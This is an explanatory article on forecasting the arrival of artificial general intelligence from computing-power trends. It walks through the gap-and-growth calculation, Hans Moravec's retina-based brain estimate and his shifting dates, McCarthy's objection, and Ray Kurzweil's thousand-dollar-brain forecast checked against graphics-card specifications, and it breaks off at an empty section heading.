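# From transistor counts to training budgets in forecasts of artificial general intelligence

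## How a forecast from computing power works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. Since the 1970s, people have tried to predict when it will arrive by estimating when there will be enough computing power for it. Computing power has grown fairly steadily for a long time, and it is easier to measure than intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the classic forecasts of this kind. Later forecasters have replaced most of the numbers but kept the method. They project how much computing power will be available, estimate how much AGI needs, and find the year in which the projection reaches the estimate.

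The term AGI is newer than the practice of forecasting from computing power. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997, and Shane Legg, who coined it again independently in 2001. Definitions still vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some forecasters also date a system's first appearance inside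 the company that built it, while others date the point when its effects show up in the economy. Forecasts with very different dates may therefore not contradict each other, and the milestone needs checking in every case.

### The gap and the growth rate

Suppose a milestone needs a certain amount of computation, the compute requirement, and people can at present get hold of some smaller amount. If the available amount multiplies by the same factor every year, the wait follows from a line of school algebra:

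years = log(needed / available) / log(yearly growth factor)

If AGI would require a thousand times the computing power now available, and the available amount doubles every year, the gap closes in just under ten years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The exact figure is the logarithm of 1,000, which is 3, divided by the logarithm of 2, which is about 0.301. Forecasters usually show this calculation on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. The requirement is a horizontal line or band, and the forecast date is where the growth line crosses it.

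Because of the logarithm, the forecast is less sensitive to errors in the requirement than to errors in the growth rate. With a doubling every year, a requirement that is ten times too low brings the date forward by only 3.3 years. But requirements can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computation, a common basis for the requirement, differ by orders of magnitude. At the same growth rate, an error of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, moves the date by twenty years. An error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally. If each doubling takes two years instead of one, the thousandfold gap takes twenty years to close instead of ten.

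### Four quantities that grow at different speeds

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not how fast a computer runs or how much computing a dollar buys. Moore (1965) argued in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that packing more components onto a chip makes each one cheaper, until too many chips come out faulty. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number was doubling roughly every year and projected 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short online history of the law, the original trend line ran through five data points, and in 1975 Moore revised the rate to the now familiar doubling every two years.

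Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. It depends on transistor counts, but also on chip design, the chips' intended use and the seller's margin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics processors typically used in machine-learning research, and every 2.95 years for the top processors at any given time. In a later analysis of the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found faster growth, about 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. These figures are based on the peak performance listed on specification sheets, and real workloads can fall well short of it.

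The speed of a single machine is a different measure from performance per dollar, because a machine can be faster just by being more expensive. Speed is usually given in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for scientific arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016, but its launch price was about 5.5 times as high after inflation, so Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improved about 37-fold. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists Nvidia's V100 chip at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for about $1 billion, including development. Fugaku was 4,000 times as fast as the V100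 but delivered only about 1/25 of the performance per dollar. A forecast based on the speeds of record-breaking supercomputers therefore partly reflects how much governments spend on them.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. It is measured in FLOP, not FLOP per second, and equals speed multiplied by time, summed over all the chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. One V100 running at full speed would need more than 30,000 years to perform that many operations. This growth is much faster than Moore's law could supply, and most of it comes from spending. Genewein and colleagues attribute about 1.5× a year to better hardware per dollar and about 2.5× to rising investment, which together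 give roughly the fourfold yearly growth they report for the largest runs over the past decade.

### Running a mind and training one

The difference between FLOP/s and FLOP matters because "enough computation for AGI" can mean enough to run a finished system or enough to produce one. Running the system at a useful pace requires hardware with a high enough rate of computation, measured in FLOP/s. Machine learning produces the system by training it, which requires a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP.

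Training is trial and error on a very large scale. In Holden Karnofsky's example on the blog Cold Takes, a voice recognition model receives a recording, guesses the words and then receives the right answer, millions of times over. Since every guess involves running the model, training takes vastly more computation than a single use. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A V100 at full speed would take a ten-thousandth of a second to classify the picture and 28 hours to train the model.

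For language models there is a handy approximation, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, also use:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute is roughly C ≈ 6ND, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger model needs more compute both to run and to train, so the two requirements rise together to some extent, but D affects only the training compute. Even with a good estimate of the brain's speed, a forecaster would still not know how much experience an artificial system would need to learn what a brain knows.

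The requirements also differ because extra time can make up for missing hardware in training, but not in running a system that has to answer at human speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a hundred days on hardware that sustains 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and about a thousand days on a tenth of that hardware. A system that has to answer at human speed would run ten times too slowly on a tenth of the hardware it needs. Carlsmith stresses that even the rate is a simplification, because a computer with ample FLOP/s leaves its arithmetic units idle if it has too little memory or too slow a connection to it.

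### Better algorithms and effective compute

The requirement also changes over time. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured it by training a series of later designs to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current interest in neural networks in 2012, and counting the operations each one used. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. By their estimate, Moore's law would have yielded a factor of 11 over the same years.

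Hernandez and Brown then multiplied two trends together. Between 2012 and 2018 the computation in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and each operation had come to do about 25 times as much, so the largest experiments had in effect 7.5 million times more to work with. The product is effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. Ho and colleagues built the same idea into a scaling law, a fitted formula that in this case predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. In their version a model of N parameters counts in year Y as if it had

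N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

parameters, where Y₀ is the base year and α′ the rate of progress, and the training data receive the same treatment. Fitted to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, this gave a halving of the required computation about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

In the forecasting formula, algorithmic progress can either lower "needed" or raise "available", with the same result. A forecaster must choose one and state the requirement in terms of the base year's algorithms, to avoid counting the gain twice. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table applies the formula to the same thousandfold gap for each curve.

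| What grows | Rate | Years to close a thousandfold gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | doubling every 2 years | 20 | Computer History Museum |
| Computing capacity of computers, 1975–2009 | doubling every 1.5 years | 15 | Our World in Data |
| Computation per dollar, graphics processors | doubling every 2.07 to 2.95 years | 21 to 29 | Epoch AI |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% a year | 17 | Epoch AI |
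| Training compute of the largest models | 5× a year | 4.3 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Effective compute | 10× a year | 3 | Genewein and colleagues |

Effective compute gives the shortest wait but is the least reliably measured. Genewein and colleagues reach their figure by multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 and rounding down, and they regard it as conservative. But *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of the algorithmic factor alone range from 3× to 60× a year. That factor may also not be separate from the others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two innovations, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both produce greater gains in larger models. If that is right, some of the apparent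 algorithmic progress comes from growing budgets and would slow if budgets grew more slowly.

A further difficulty in forecasting AGI is that the measurements concern things AI could already do. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, raises the possibility that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they produce new ones. Hernandez and Brown suspected the reverse. They argued that the first system to do something new often needs at least a hundred times less compute than scaling up its predecessors would, a reduction their method does not count. The first view implies a later date for AGI and the second an earlier one, but neither has much direct evidence behind it.

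### The premise about software

The formula gives the year in which enough computation becomes available, but it has no term for whether anyone knows how to build AGI. AGI arrives that year only if somebody has the right software by then. Carlsmith calls this the basic objection to forecasts from hardware alone.

Training partly answers the objection. As Carlsmith notes, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so a forecast that counts training compute already accounts for at least part of the programming. Epoch AI adds a historical argument for treating computation as the main bottleneck, which is that researchers had proposed many of the designs behind modern AI decades earlier, but these became competitive only when more computing power arrived. This is fair evidence about the ideas that worked, but it cannot show that the ideas still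 needed for AGI already exist and lack only the hardware. An estimate of training compute also assumes that training of that kind, on that scale, would produce the ability in question. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of forecasts that start from the brain, which assume that brain-equivalent computation would lead to AGI, though nobody has demonstrated this.

Every forecaster who uses the formula has to fill this gap, either with an argument that cheap hardware will lead people to write the missing programs or with a theory of what training can find. The forecasts differ more in how they fill it than in their growth curves.

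## Hans Moravec's retina calculation and its changing dates

Moravec thought the software would follow once the hardware was good enough and cheap enough. He came to this view in the early 1970s as a student of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, when he found that his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. He later built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. The milestone he forecast, described in his magazine article *Rise of the Robots* (1999), was a freely moving machine with a human being's intellectual abilities. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because the machine has to see and move about as well as think. To ​predict when it would arrive, he estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), the usual measure of computer speed at the time.

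### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec set out the calculation most fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain, and each carries signals about one small patch of the image, where the retina has detected an edge or a movement. Moravec took the retina to process about ten such images a second. From robot vision he knew that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video image. Matching the retina therefore takes

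1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre, the whole needs

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec's estimate is for efficient programs that do the brain's job by imitating the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second.

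The estimate for the retina is well supported, since biologists understand what the retina does and programmers had written code for a similar task. The step from the retina to the brain is much less well supported, and in *Robots, After All* (2003) Moravec himself called it a "risky extrapolation". The result depends heavily on the measure used for scaling. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instructions per second instead of 10¹⁴. Moravec preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. In the 1999 article he scaled by weight and counted only the layer of the retina that holds the image-processing circuitry, which is a tenth of a millimetre of the retina's half-millimetre thickness. Counting the full thickness would have cut the result to about a fifth.

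The Foresight Institute's blog post *Early retirement* adds that the retina is probably highly optimised for its one function, does not learn, and, unlike the brain, does not consist mainly of bundles of wiring. Its author still accepts Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound and guesses that the true requirement is between 10% and 100% of it.

Moravec also checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on specialised chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to equal Deep Blue's speed, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the near-equal match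 as support for the retina figure.

The check is weak because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. A ratio of a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed about as plausible. McCarthy interpreted Deep Blue differently in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007). He thought chess programs used enormous amounts of computation to make up for mechanisms of thought that their designers did not understand, and that with better understanding, a program would play as well using far less. If he was right, Deep Blue's speed is evidence about its method but only weak evidence about the brain.

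### How the requirement and the dates moved

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) reviews Moravec's earlier forecasts. He made the first in 1974, before the retina calculation. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10¹² operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. Intel had begun selling a single-chip computer, and Moravec imagined connecting a million of them. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could do this in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

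Two years later, the estimated price of human equivalence had dropped. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec again found a gap of about a million between brain and computer, this time using two methods. The first was an early form of the vision argument. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second on million-pixel images, while a PDP-10 would need 160 seconds for one, making it 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this figure by a factor of ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. The second method used information theory to compare how many different states a brain and a computer could pass through in a second. A small machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in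 five years and tenfold in the next five, bringing the price of human equivalence down to a million dollars by about 1986. But his price chart showed a steadier fall of tenfold every five years, at which rate the same reduction would have taken fifteen years. The 1986 date therefore depended on a burst of progress that he expected from the microprocessor.

No crash programme came, and by the end of the 1970s Moravec thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a sufficient supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even this seemed unlikely to him. He then redid the retina estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988) and got 10¹³ operations per second for the brain. He recalled in 2004 that he had scaled by neuron count, although this figure implies a brain-to-retina ratio of 10,000, ten times what the neuron counts in the 1998 paper would give.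 In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised the requirement to 10¹⁴. The expected date for a cheap machine hardly changed, because computers had begun to improve faster. Moravec's chart of about 150 machines since 1900 plotted the MIPS that $1,000 would buy. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

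| Written | Operations per second | What Moravec dated | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Crash programme costing a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| 1976 | a million times a PDP-10 | Linked processors costing $1 million | about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Supercomputer costing $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Personal computer costing $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Largest supercomputers | about 2008 |
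| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Computer costing about $1,000 | 2020s |
| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | Robot with human intellectual abilities | by 2040 |

Later writers have quoted 2010, the 2020s and 2040 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. He gave 2010 for an expensive machine with enough computing power, the 2020s for a cheap one, and 2040 for a finished robot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, builds *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) around an imaginary Moravec who predicts strong AI for about 2010. In Moravec's own book, 2010 is the date by which a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough.

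Moravec cared more about the cheap machine. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He argued that machines with human abilities would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, found this threshold hard to understand, because a $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and a human worker earns several hundred times that. She put the threshold at about $1 million, which brings the date forward by a little over a decade. Her argument is better for office work. Moravec was thinking of mobile robots, whose computers would at best replace a driver at perhaps $10 an hour. But even with robots, a laboratory could build the first one at a higher cost than buyers would pay for a product.

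The 2040 date has also caused confusion. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* said in 1999 that closing the gap between home computers and the brain would take 30 or 40 years, which gives 2029 to 2039. An updated edition, which contains figures for 2008 and is usually cited as a 2009 text, says "20 or 30 years", which gives 2028 to 2038. Moravec had only subtracted the years that had passed, and both editions expect the robot by 2040. Grace took the updated figure as a lengthening of the forecast, and it is later than the 2020s of the 1998 paper.

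Neither of Moravec's ranges follows from the growth rate in the articles. In the original, he describes a millionfold gap and says computing power doubled every year in the 1990s. At that pace, the gap would close in 20 years. In the update, he describes a gap of at least ten thousandfold, which yearly doubling would close in 13 years. His ranges imply a doubling roughly every year and a half to two years, though he did not say so explicitly.

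In 2003 Moravec offered a separate argument that gives almost the same date without using computer speeds. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains like a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. If evolutionary time is a rough guide to engineering difficulty, the remaining 350 million years of evolution should take robot builders about 35 years, which gives a date of 2038. The analogy is loose, but this is the only place where Moravec separately estimated how long the design work would take.

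### The thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec argued that AI had not improved as enormously as computers since the 1950s because AI researchers had not been using the improved computers. He was answering the objection that this gap counted against tying AI to hardware. *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his next book, traces the machines they used. In the mid-1960s, with generous defence funding after Sputnik, they had machines that cost $10 million. They had to make do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The price of computing and the money available for each machine fell at about the same speed, so the power behind a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, barely enough to match an insect on his scale.

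Around 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, so further progress made them faster. The typical AI program had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years computers became good at reading print and transcribing speech, and in 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon drove itself more than 95% of the way across the United States. Chess programmers, by comparison, had been borrowing computer companies' best machines since about 1960, and their programs improved throughout the period when the rest of the field stood still.

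This is decent evidence that hardware held back some kinds of AI, above all vision and speech, but weaker evidence that hardware sets the pace of AI in general. As Moravec noted, chess attracted gifted programmers and chip designers as well as fast machines. Chess also rewards brute search more than most tasks do. In a commentary on the 1998 paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, one could speed it up greatly by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. The argument has a gap here, since the same budgets that bought slower machines also paid for more researchers.

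Moravec's account of where the programs would come from changed over the years. In 1974 he expected the algorithms to be evolved on the growing computer. In 1976 he wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that researchers were wasting effort on clever shortcuts because their machines were too slow. He compared this to early aviation, where a strong enough engine would get almost any shape off the ground and builders could refine the wings afterwards.

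By 1998 Moravec was relying on automatic learning. He observed that programs at 1 MIPS had worked best when people tuned them by hand, but that programs at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable settings that automatic learning did better. He expected computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in the robot, to process large sets of examples and copy the results into every machine sold. Sales of simple robots would then fund robots with the minds of mice, then monkeys, then people.

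### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy thought AI mainly lacked theory. Moravec recalled that McCarthy used to joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In May 1976 McCarthy answered his student's essay in a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He believed that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

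The best argument in the notes uses Moravec's own estimates against him. They imply that a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to do everything the human visual system does to one large picture. A newer model would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, he could run it slowly on a single picture and show that it worked. Nobody could do this, so McCarthy called the claim that such solutions were known "simply false".

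Speed matters to research because programmers learn by running a program, seeing it fail and changing it, and a two-day wait makes that almost impossible. Moravec made a similar point in 1998, when he wrote that memories were too small and research careers too short for more elaborate experiments. Even on this defence, though, researchers still had to find the solution. Better hardware could speed up the search, but hardware price curves don't show how long it will take.

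In his fuller reply, Moravec argued that McCarthy's view came from working on the wrong part of the mind. Early programs did arithmetic and logic well on very limited computers because people do these things badly, with brains that evolved for other purposes. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec granted that the idea that hardware was adequate but concepts were missing could seem plausible for reasoning. He called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

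In 2007 McCarthy still held that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would come. Nobody has shown that a 1970s computer could run human-level AI, and the claim is almost impossible to refute because a sufficiently clever program might exist. But his conclusion that the date was unpredictable requires only that some of the ideas were still missing, which was clearly true in 1976.

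### What the hardware record shows

Yudkowsky grants that Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer forecast and gives 2008 as the year in which a machine reached 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several supercomputers could already do more than that. The TOP500 rankings, which time the world's fastest computers twice a year on a large problem in linear algebra, support this. In June 2001 the leading machine in TOP500 (2001), ASCI White, reached 7.2 trillion operations per second in the test and had a theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion. TOP500 (2002), the November list, puts Japan's Earth Simulator, installed that year, in first place at 35.86 trillion. A year later, TOP500 (2003) lists three machines that had passed 10 trillion. By this test, a machine first passed 10 trillion in 2002, six years before Yudkowsky's date.

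The rankings count floating-point operations and Moravec counted instructions, but this difference does not justify the later date. By Grace's conversion, 10 trillion instructions per second correspond to about 4 trillion floating-point operations per second, which ASCI White had already exceeded. Moravec's price condition was also met before 2008. *Mind Children* had given a price of $10 million and a date before 2010. The third-ranked machine on the 2003 list, which Virginia Tech assembled from 1,100 Apple computers, cost about $6 million and ran at 10.28 trillion operations per second.

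The forecast for cheap machines has also been fairly accurate. Grace found that hardware prices in 2015 were within about a factor of three of Moravec's extrapolated curve. The V100 chip in Carlsmith's 2020 report met the final requirement at ten times the target price, at the start of the decade Moravec had named. The chip reaches that speed in specialised arithmetic, not in general instructions, but modern AI uses that kind of arithmetic.

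In 2003 a university could spend less than Moravec had budgeted and get all the computing power that *Mind Children* required for a humanlike machine, but nobody knew how to program one. Raising the requirement to 10¹⁴ delayed the test of his forecast by some years. But Grace calculated that by 2015 that much computing cost around $3 an hour. She wrote that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

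Moravec wrote in 1999 that if his assumption was wrong, people would one day find skills that robots could not acquire even with enough computing power to match the whole brain. The robot he predicted for 2040 is not due for another fourteen years, but simpler robots provided an earlier test. In the 1999 article, he expected that by about 2010 robots with 5,000 MIPS and the minds of lizards would do almost any simple chore. By 2008 his company, Seegrid, was selling robots with about 5,000 MIPS. They pulled loads around warehouses along routes that a person had walked them through, which was useful but far from doing almost any simple chore. In the updated article, Moravec raised the requirement for such robots to 20,000 MIPS, and the requirement for reliable navigation in unfamiliar places from 1,000 MIPS to 10,000. The requirements had risen as the hardware approached them, which is what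 one would expect if something other than hardware was limiting the robots.

Moravec's view that hardware is important has held up better than the views of most of his critics. In an essay quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), a machine-learning researcher describes spending months at Oxford designing elegant special-purpose models, which a simple system with far more training compute beat in early 2021. The researcher then found the same lesson in Moravec's 1976 paper.

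But most of the computation that mattered was for training, which Moravec's calculation does not cover. His 10¹⁴ operations per second is the speed needed to run a finished mind. Even the factory computer he imagined, a thousand times as fast as the robot's, would take about 30 years to complete one of today's largest training runs.

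## Ray Kurzweil's thousand-dollar brain

Ray Kurzweil thought engineers could get the missing software by copying it from the human brain. Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, and his bestselling books brought forecasts based on computing power to a wide public. He expected machines to have the full range of human abilities, including musical and emotional ones, by 2029. His check was the Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations with a computer and with people, and the computer passes if they cannot reliably tell which one it is. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's raw computing power earlier, around 2020.

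### Counting connections

Moravec had scaled up from what one piece of nervous tissue does, but Kurzweil counted parts. He published his estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), with 2019 as the date for the $1,000 computer, and showed the working in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The brain has about 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and he took each connection to perform 200 calculations a second:

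10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's final figure. Kurzweil called it conservatively high and wrote that efficient simulations of brain regions seem to need about 1,000 times less computation than the theoretical capacity of the neurons they replace. Applied to the whole brain, that reduction would lower the requirement to 2 × 10¹³, which is less than Moravec's figure.

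In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil put the requirement at 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a functional simulation, which does what each brain region does without modelling every cell. Simulating each neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

In both 2001 and 2005 Kurzweil gave two dates for the $1,000 computer. One was around 2020, which he repeated in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) on the strength of the semiconductor industry's projections. The other was around 2023 and came from a formula he had fitted to the history of computing:

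S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023 but only 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 2020, about a ninth of what he needed. The figure grows tenfold in three years because computing power more than doubles every year by that point on his curve.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, is for a different event, the Singularity, when he expected change to become too fast for unaided people to follow. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he chose the time when each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts could not see why the disruption would come so late, since machines would equal all human brains by the early 2030s.

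### Growth beyond the transistor

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by the instructions per second they delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic chart, the points curved upwards. By his reading, the computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

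Kurzweil called the pattern the law of accelerating returns. Unlike Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip, it describes price-performance and covers machines that had no transistors. His chart begins with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census and runs through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and as it nears its limit, engineers have a growing incentive to develop the next. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

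He also offered a mathematical model of the cause. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power a dollar buys. If V is proportional to W, and engineers gain knowledge at a rate proportional to V because they design new computers with the old ones, then

dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀ × exp(kt)

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers grows exponentially as well, the growth rate itself rises, as the chart seemed to show.

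The result requires dW/dt to be exactly proportional to W, and Kurzweil had little independent evidence for this. Suppose instead that dW/dt is proportional to W raised to some power a. If a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, as he noted in the 2005 appendix. If a is less than 1, because each advance makes the next one harder to find, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. He defended his choice of a = 1 as conservative, since inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. But the model's prediction depends on this unmeasured number, so the model cannot add much to the trend it was meant to explain.

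Later data suggest that the acceleration stopped. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005 and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months, slower than the one year he gave in 2001. His formula implies a gain of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the gain he reported. He was right that price-performance would keep growing quickly as transistors approached their limits, which many people had doubted.

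### What the money bought

A consumer graphics card is a good test of Kurzweil's $1,000 computer because it is the cheapest way for most people to buy a lot of computing power. His chart uses constant dollars, and $1,000 in 1999 was worth about $1,550 in 2020 and a little over $1,900 in 2025. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3090 cost $1,499 at launch in September 2020, and the RTX 5090 cost $1,999 in January 2025. These prices exclude the rest of the computer, so the comparison slightly favours Kurzweil.

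The answer depends on numerical precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the chip can process more of them per second. The table uses Nvidia's peak specifications but excludes the doubling that Nvidia advertises for networks in which half the values are zero.

| Card | Precision | Operations per second | Times too slow for 10¹⁶ | Times too slow for 2 × 10¹⁶ |
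|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 32-bit | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 280 | 560 |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 70 | 140 |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 4-bit | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ | 18 | 35 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 95 | 190 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 16-bit | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 24 | 48 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 4-bit | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 6 | 12 |

The low-precision rows are probably closest to what Kurzweil meant. His projections assumed hardware specialised for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. He expected each calculation on such hardware to cost at least 100 times less than on an ordinary processor. Graphics cards have since become that kind of hardware, but the 2020 card still fell short of his lower requirement by a factor of 18 in 4-bit arithmetic and 70 in 16-bit. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of graphics processors used in machine learning doubles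 roughly every two years. If that pace continues, a card at this price will reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2030 in 4-bit arithmetic and around 2034 in 16-bit.

His forecast for the largest machines was more accurate. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010, and in the TOP500 rankings the leading machine passed 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second in November 2011 and 2 × 10¹⁶ in June 2013. Governments, unlike a buyer with $1,000, could make up for slower gains in price-performance by spending more.

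In 2000 Kurzweil said that if his figure for the brain was off by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by only nine years. That holds if computing power doubles slightly faster than once a year. If it doubles every two years, the same error moves the date by twenty years. The hardware forecast would hold if efficient simulation reduced the requirement a thousandfold, to 2 × 10¹³, since the 2020 card exceeds that figure at every precision in the table. But his own curve would have reached that lower requirement in about 2014, and an even longer delay would have had to be attributed to software.

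### Copying the brain

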